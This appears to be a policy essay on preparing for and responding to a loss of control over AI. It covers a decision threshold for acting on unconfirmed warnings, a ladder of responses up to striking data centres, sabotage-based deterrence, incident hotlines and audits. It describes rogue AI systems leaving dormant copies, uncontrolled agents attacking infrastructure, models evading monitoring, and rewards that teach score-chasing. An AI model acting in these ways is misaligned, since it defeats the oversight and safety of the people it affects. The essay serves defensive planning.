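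The plan should also cover what happens after the system is contained. Gruetzemacher warns that if officials reconnect everything before removing the threat, they may face it again, since a hostile system could leave dormant copies on other devices. For the most extreme case, Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers shutting down the global internet and using electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics. Only national governments could consider such steps, which would themselves do enormous damage.

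IFP wants the US government's AI testing centre to write guidelines for the "day after" a sudden jump in AI abilities. The guidelines would set risk thresholds, specify how closely people must supervise automated research, and include a plan for moving researchers and chips from dangerous work to defence. IFP thinks the main value would come from government and industry planning together, even if nobody followed the guidelines exactly. That is reasonable, but when planning for loss of control, they must also decide who can give orders, or they may end up arguing about it during the crisis.

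### Preparation times compared

| Defence | Preparation time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Patch for one serious flaw | About two weeks on average | Sourced, but probably leaves out slow cases |
| Better patching across one organisation | 9 months | Assumed |
| National repair of open-source code | 3 years | Sourced, from a proposal |
| Self-run forensic model | 3 months | Assumed |
| List of named contacts | 1 month | Assumed |
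| Legal power over data centres | More than 11 months in Parliament, then a lead-in period | Sourced, from the UK bill |
| DNA screening at one company | 3 months | Assumed |
| DNA screening law | 2 years | Assumed |
| Regional stock of respirators | 5 months | Assumed |
| Emergency radios and offline payments | 8 months | Assumed |
| Generators and manual controls at several hospitals | 18 months | Assumed |
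| New power line | About 10 years | Sourced |
| Response plan with two rehearsals | 4 months | Assumed |

### A schedule for six months' warning

Suppose a regional planner has $10 million and assumes six months of warning. The region has 12 hospitals, and fitting each with generators and manual controls costs $500,000. All the costs here are invented.

Any defence that takes more than six months has to start now. The contacts, the response plan and the forensic model could wait, but the planner starts them now too because they are cheap and help people recognise an attack or respond to a warning. A warning may come only after the harm has begun, as it did for Hugging Face.

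This leaves enough for seven hospitals and a reserve of $1 million. Contractors finish the first hospital in month 6 and another every two months. The last three columns show what is ready when the harm begins, six months after the warning:

| Defence | Cost | Start | Warning now, harm in month 6 | Warning in month 6, harm in month 12 | Warning in month 12, harm in month 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
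| Named contacts | $0.1m | Now | Ready | Ready | Ready |
| Response plan and rehearsals | $0.4m | Now | Ready | Ready | Ready |
| Self-run forensic model | $1.0m | Now | Ready | Ready | Ready |
| Better patching | $2.5m | Now | Unfinished | Ready | Ready |
| Radios and offline payments | $1.5m | Now | Unfinished | Ready | Ready |
| Generators and manual controls | $3.5m | Now | 1 hospital | 4 hospitals | 7 hospitals |
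| Reserve, for example for respirators | $1.0m | On warning | Ready | Ready | Ready |

If the warning comes now, most hospitals will still have no fallback when the harm begins, even if work starts immediately. The planner should therefore start by equipping the hospitals with the most patients on life support.

The reserve would pay for two more hospitals if the planner spent it now. Keeping it lets the planner buy respirators if the warning concerns a virus, or rent generators for the remaining hospitals if it concerns the power grid. But other regions would probably place the same orders on the same day. If that doubled the respirators' delivery time to ten months, they would arrive four months after the harm began. The planner could reduce this risk by paying a supplier in advance for a guaranteed place in the queue.

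The choice also depends on having six months of warning. With only one month, respirators ordered with normal delivery would again arrive four months late. A planner who doubts that the warning will last at least five months should buy them now and accept having no reserve.

The schedule leaves out the legal power over data centres and the DNA screening law because a regional government can't enact them. A national government that expects six months' warning has to start work on both before the warning comes.

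## Acting on an unconfirmed warning

The regional planner has a $1 million reserve to use when a warning arrives. But the warning may come from one anonymous employee, or from a hospital that can't tell an AI agent from a criminal gang, and there may be no time to confirm it before the harm begins. The planner has to decide how much certainty each response needs.

### The action threshold

Let L be the loss if the threat is real and nobody acts, e the share of that loss that an action averts, C the cost of acting, and F the extra harm the action does if the alarm is false. If the threat is real, acting saves eL and costs C. If it isn't, acting costs C + F. When p is the probability that the threat is real, acting is better on average if p(eL − C) is greater than (1 − p)(C + F), which simplifies to

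p > (C + F) / (eL + F)

In two invented cases, the loss L is 100 units. Isolating a network for a few days costs 1 unit, does no extra harm if the alarm is false, and averts 30% of the loss if it is true. The threshold for acting is a 1/30 probability, or about 3%, that the alarm is true. A hostile strike on a foreign data centre also costs 1 unit and averts 60% of the loss, but it does 50 units of extra harm if the alarm is false, for example through retaliation. Its threshold is 51/110, or about 46%.

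F affects the threshold for the strike far more than C does. Doubling C raises the threshold only to 47%, while doubling F raises it to 63%. A careful estimate of the retaliation is therefore more useful to an official than a careful estimate of the operation's cost.

An action that passes its threshold is better than doing nothing, but another action may be better still. At a probability of 50%, the strike saves 4 units on average and isolating the network saves 14. The strike saves more than isolation only when the probability is above 62.5%.

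A decision to strike a site also has to rest on the probability that the system is at that site. In the earlier worked example, the probability that a capable system exists rose to 71% after a signal. If two sites are equally likely to hold it, the probability for each is about 36%, too low to justify striking either.

Waiting for better evidence often saves more than acting at once. Suppose the threat has a 50% chance of being real, and a one-day check would come back positive 90% of the time if it is real and 10% if it isn't. Waiting for the result reduces the share of the loss that a strike would avert from 60% to 50%. Striking only after a positive result saves 19.5 units on average, compared with 4 for striking immediately. Waiting is better unless it cuts the share averted to below about 16%.

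If a hospital isolates its network whenever the probability reaches a threshold as low as 3%, most of its alarms will be false, and staff may start to ignore them. If each false alarm does 2 units of harm in this way, the threshold rises from 3% to about 9%.

### A ladder of responses

Planners can use the rule to arrange responses from the easily reversible to the irreversible. The figures in brackets are invented values of C, F and e, again with L = 100:

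| Response | Threshold (C, F, e) | Evidence needed | Who decides | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save logs and call named contacts | 1% (0.1, 0, 0.1) | One report with a known origin | Duty manager | 24 hours |
| Isolate a network | 3% (1, 0, 0.3) | Unexplained activity on that network | Head of security | 3 days |
| Suspend a model or a test | 10% (2, 1, 0.3) | Logs or a repeatable test pointing to that model | The developer or a regulator | 7 days |
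| Shut down a data centre | 22% (5, 5, 0.4) | Traces leading to that site, and an operator who can't stop the system | A minister, with rapid court review | 3 days |
| Secretly sabotage a foreign project | 35% (1, 25, 0.5) | Two independent sources on the same project | Head of government, who informs senior legislators | Order lapses after 7 days if unused |
| Strike a foreign site | 46% (1, 50, 0.6) | As above for that exact site, after milder steps have failed | Head of government, after hearing a team that argues against the strike | Order lapses after 24 hours if unused |

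Each of the first four steps ends on its expiry date unless somebody renews it. Nobody can undo a strike, so its expiry date applies to the permission to strike, which should not outlast the evidence behind it.

Before officials isolate a network, they should decide what would justify renewing the isolation. If nothing happens for three days, the alarm may have been false or the isolation may have worked. Reconnecting one closely watched machine would give them better evidence than another week of isolation without incident.

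OpenAI's staff decided against the third step when they let the ExploitGym run continue in June 2026. The US government took that step against Anthropic the same month. Zvi's *AI #173* recounts that the government used export controls to take Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 offline on a Friday evening. Amazon had told officials about a "jailbreak" of Fable, and they thought Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not take it seriously enough.

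According to Zvi, the jailbreak amounted to asking Fable to fix some code, and two other models easily found the same weaknesses. If so, suspending Fable could have prevented very little harm, because an attacker could use another model. In the table, lowering e from 0.3 to 0.03 raises the threshold for suspending a model from about 10% to 75%. Officials could have quickly checked whether other models found the same weaknesses by giving them the same code.

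The order also set a poor condition for lifting the ban. The government said Fable could return once Anthropic fixed the problem. Zvi argues that this was impossible, because a model that can repair flaws must be able to find them. The models came back on 1 July, according to Lawfare. A fixed expiry date would have made the government reconsider its evidence sooner.

### What officials did in exercises

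RAND's 2025 exercises put players in this position, since nobody could at first tell them who had attacked Los Angeles. Seventeen current or former officials took part, seven of them at the most senior level. They included people from the defence, state, treasury and commerce departments and the intelligence agencies. Eleven of the officials were in the fourth session, and each other session had between one and three.

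Smith and colleagues report that players would have treated a Chinese attack as an act of war, but would have wanted a broad coalition that included China if terrorists had been responsible. Players also said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive and preventive action, even if that action was itself disruptive.

That reaction can be reasonable, because the prospect of more attacks raises L. But that prospect doesn't make any particular suspect more likely to be guilty, and it doesn't change F. Here F would have been large, because mobilising against China would have deprived the United States of the partner it needed if the culprit was an uncontrolled AI system.

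Players said they lacked information they needed to judge a response. They could not quickly identify who owned the AI agents or tell an accident from an attack, and they did not know which infrastructure to disconnect first. They also asked for estimates of the social and economic damage their own emergency measures would do. C and F in the threshold formula depend on those estimates.

Players in every session wanted to counterattack once they knew uncontrolled agents were responsible, but they did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also wanted rules of engagement for such an opponent, and a back channel to China set up before any crisis. In the two sessions that discussed the public's role, some players thought civilians might help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared civilians would wreck equipment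 needed for the recovery.

Smith and colleagues don't report how many players favoured each option, so the exercises can't show how often officials would act too soon. The scenario also resolved the uncertainty after a week, which might not happen in a real crisis. A harder exercise would leave the culprit unknown and make players state a probability before each choice.

RAND has since run related exercises. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises, with 119 participants, about the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members.

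### Iraq's weapons and a false nuclear alarm

Real governments have acted on unconfirmed threats with far more time than RAND's players had. In October 2002, a US National Intelligence Estimate judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country afterwards, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

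An AI analyst could easily repeat some of the errors. The claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories depended heavily on one defector, code-named Curveball, whose account reached American analysts through German intelligence as nearly 100 separate reports. Analysts also tended to treat missing evidence as a sign of skilful concealment. They had some reason to, because Iraq had deceived inspectors in the 1990s, but this assumption meant that almost nothing could count against their theory.

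Neither dissent nor inspections stopped the decision to invade. The State Department's intelligence bureau rejected the nuclear judgement, and experts at the Energy Department doubted that some aluminium tubes Iraq had bought were meant for enriching uranium. United Nations inspectors returned in November 2002, made more than 700 visits and found no stockpiles.

How much this should have changed an analyst's mind depends on how likely inspectors were to find the weapons if they existed. Suppose inspectors would never report a find by mistake, and the analyst began 90% sure that Iraq had the weapons. If inspectors had a 60% chance of finding real stockpiles, finding nothing lowers the analyst's probability to 78%. If they had a 95% chance, it falls to 31%. With a threshold for invading near the 46% in the strike example, the decision would depend on this one estimate. But the governments never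 agreed on what a fruitless search would mean.

They also badly underestimated F. American officials expected a short war, but the conflict killed more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians. Historians still dispute how much the intelligence drove the decision and how much leaders used it to justify a choice they had already made. If leaders had already made up their minds, a better estimate of p would not have stopped the war.

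On 26 September 1983, a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, had minutes to decide whether a missile warning was real. New early-warning satellites indicated that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm, and he was right. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

Petrov reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he distrusted the new satellite system. Ground radar, which worked independently of the satellites, showed nothing. He later admitted he had been far from certain. He could not launch missiles himself, and his superiors might have doubted the alarm too, so nobody knows how close the world came to war.

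In both cases, independent evidence contradicted the alarm. In 1983 that evidence reached someone who was willing to act on it, but in 2003 there was no agreement on how it should affect the decision. Officials responding to an AI warning could settle this before they send investigators by writing down which findings would lead them to scale back their response.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists want states to openly threaten to take the top two steps of the ladder. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer.

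Hendrycks and colleagues argue that any state racing for dominance through AI endangers the others. It may lose control of its system, in which case everyone may suffer, or it may keep control and be able to overpower its rivals. Those rivals therefore have a strong motive to sabotage the project first, and sabotage is relatively easy. They could degrade a training run with a covert cyberattack or, at the extreme, bomb the data centre. A state that expects this gains little by racing. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in this position.

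This argument is attractive because it doesn't depend on trust between rivals, a treaty, or goodwill inside a company, and because the threat alone might prevent a dangerous project.

The main objection is that a state has to know what its rivals are doing. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival has a project dangerous enough to justify sabotage, and that intelligence agencies would raise an alarm 50% of the time if it did and 10% of the time if it didn't. After an alarm, the probability that the project exists is only about 21%, well below both sabotage thresholds in the ladder. Agencies would have to cut their false alarm rate to 3% before an alarm raised the probability above the threshold for a strike.

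Hendrycks and colleagues could answer that L is much larger when a state's survival is at stake. If L is 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold for a strike drops to about 8%, and the threat is credible even with poor intelligence. But a state that acts on every such alarm will be wrong about four times in five. It might also miss half of the dangerous projects, and a rival that knew this could gamble on staying hidden.

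Public estimates of the US–China gap show how little outsiders know. In September, President Trump said the United States led by at least a year, perhaps a year and a half, and that some people said two, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A difference of two years could determine whether a rival still can't do a task T or already did it months ago.

Hendrycks and colleagues offer a partial reply. They want states to spy on rival projects, make data centres more transparent, and adapt their verification methods as AI changes. They also want states to communicate their escalation ladders clearly and to build data centres far from cities, which would lower F. They call surveilling rivals and setting thresholds "wicked problems", which need constant adjustment and have no purely technical fix.

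Better information would make alarms much more reliable. If transparency raised the detection probability to 80% and cut false alarms to 1%, an alarm would bring the probability that a more capable system exists to about 81%. But a state would have to reveal enough to its rivals to make this possible, which would also show them what to attack. Transparency would also have to cover what runs inside known buildings, which satellites and chip records can't show. And threats can't work if an uncontrolled system has no operator to deter, or if a developer doesn't realise how capable its model is.

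### Hotlines between governments

A hotline is a much easier way to reduce the uncertainty. At their September summit in Washington, Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to improve crisis communication between their militaries. RAND's players had asked for something similar a year earlier. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

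The governments have published few details. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that they had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that one government might call the other if an AI agent gained unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. He adds that each government first has to make its own companies report serious incidents. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a higher threshold, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

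A caller on a hotline can report only what it knows. OpenAI took weeks to connect its agents with Hugging Face, so a hotline would have gone unused for most of that time. A bare denial is also weak evidence. If there is a 40% chance that a rival is behind an attack, and the rival would deny it 90% of the time if guilty and always if innocent, a denial lowers the probability only to about 38%. Server logs that investigators could match against their own would be far more persuasive.

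Bessent said Trump and Xi also agreed in November that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. The agreement could prevent a machine from ordering a strike on a false alarm, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included it. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

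### Outside reviewers with access

Inspectors can find things that the other side would not volunteer. METR's review of Anthropic's AI research shows how this might work inside a company. METR studied internal data and interviewed employees for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR also found that the company's public risk report understated the acceleration.

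An analyst can use this finding to estimate the gap between internal and public models. The gap doubles if internal progress is twice as fast as public progress. METR's estimate is a reason to take the doubled figure seriously for Anthropic, although public scores may already reflect part of the acceleration.

Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued, in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that the details were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster. Rival states would have the same worry. They could let inspectors report only whether a developer had crossed an agreed limit, but everyone else would then have to trust the inspectors.

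### Shared measures of capability

Developers have also proposed publishing comparable numbers. On 22 November, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki suggested *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, with lower scores being better. On OpenAI's logarithmic scale, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The groundbreaking mathematics began at about 0.76, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. Developers would agree on a limit, and none would cross it until they had reached a stated milestone in monitoring AI behaviour.

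Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They write that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, which put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it increasingly makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. A shared measure might reduce the competitive disadvantage of the next pause, because a developer could see whether its rivals were close behind.

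Developers could use perplexity as a warning of new abilities before anybody tests for them, since they can measure it during pretraining. But it doesn't reflect most of what later training adds, as the figures for GPT-4o, o1 and o3 showed. According to IT之家's report of the reply that Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published on 4 December, GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3, with an error of 0.876, but scored 12 points lower on Anthropic's capability index. A limit on perplexity would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 first, even though it was the weaker model.

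Kaplan also warns that developers could game the number, or respond to a limit by relying more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores. Pachocki concedes that developers use different test data. The published figures come from OpenAI's internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the November proposal does not specify the milestone or who would check it. Pachocki gave one example of a milestone, a successor to today's tools for monitoring a model's written reasoning.

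Kaplan prefers a mix of measures, including capability tests after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors who work inside the company. Developers would also wait before using a new model internally to build its successor. On 30 November, Amodei called for laws requiring risk assessments, independent testing and oversight, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*.

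In September, Anthropic had already proposed three measures of its own: the share of AI research that Claude leads, how well the company supervises its agents, and the share of research computing spent on safety. Infobae reports that Anthropic's monitors blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or one in every 47,000. Safety's share of research computing was 6% in one week of July.

| Proposal | What it would reveal | What it could miss |
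|---|---|---|
| US–China incident channel | Accidents that one side knows about and chooses to report | Covert projects, and incidents nobody has traced |
| OpenAI's perplexity figures | A leap in pretraining, possibly before release | Gains from later training |
| Capability tests after training (Kaplan) | How far internal models are ahead of public ones | Abilities that testers fail to bring out |
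| Tests of evading monitoring (Kaplan) | Whether a developer could still notice misbehaviour | Tricks that testers did not think of |
| Share of research that AI leads | Signs that progress may speed up | Abilities unrelated to research |
| Auditors inside the company (Kaplan) | Undisclosed models and internal incidents | Anything the company withholds from them |
| Independent testing by law (Amodei) | Dangerous abilities, including at unwilling developers | Projects outside the law's reach |

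Kaplan's proposal to wait before using a model internally gives auditors time to test the model before it speeds up work on the next one, though the wait by itself reveals nothing.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's proposals could also strengthen each other. An auditor could test every company's models on a collection of new text that no developer had trained on. Models divide text into pieces of different sizes, which makes their perplexity hard to compare, but measuring the error per character would largely avoid this problem. The auditor could then test the same models again after all their training, and a developer that had held down one of these two results while raising the other would stand out.
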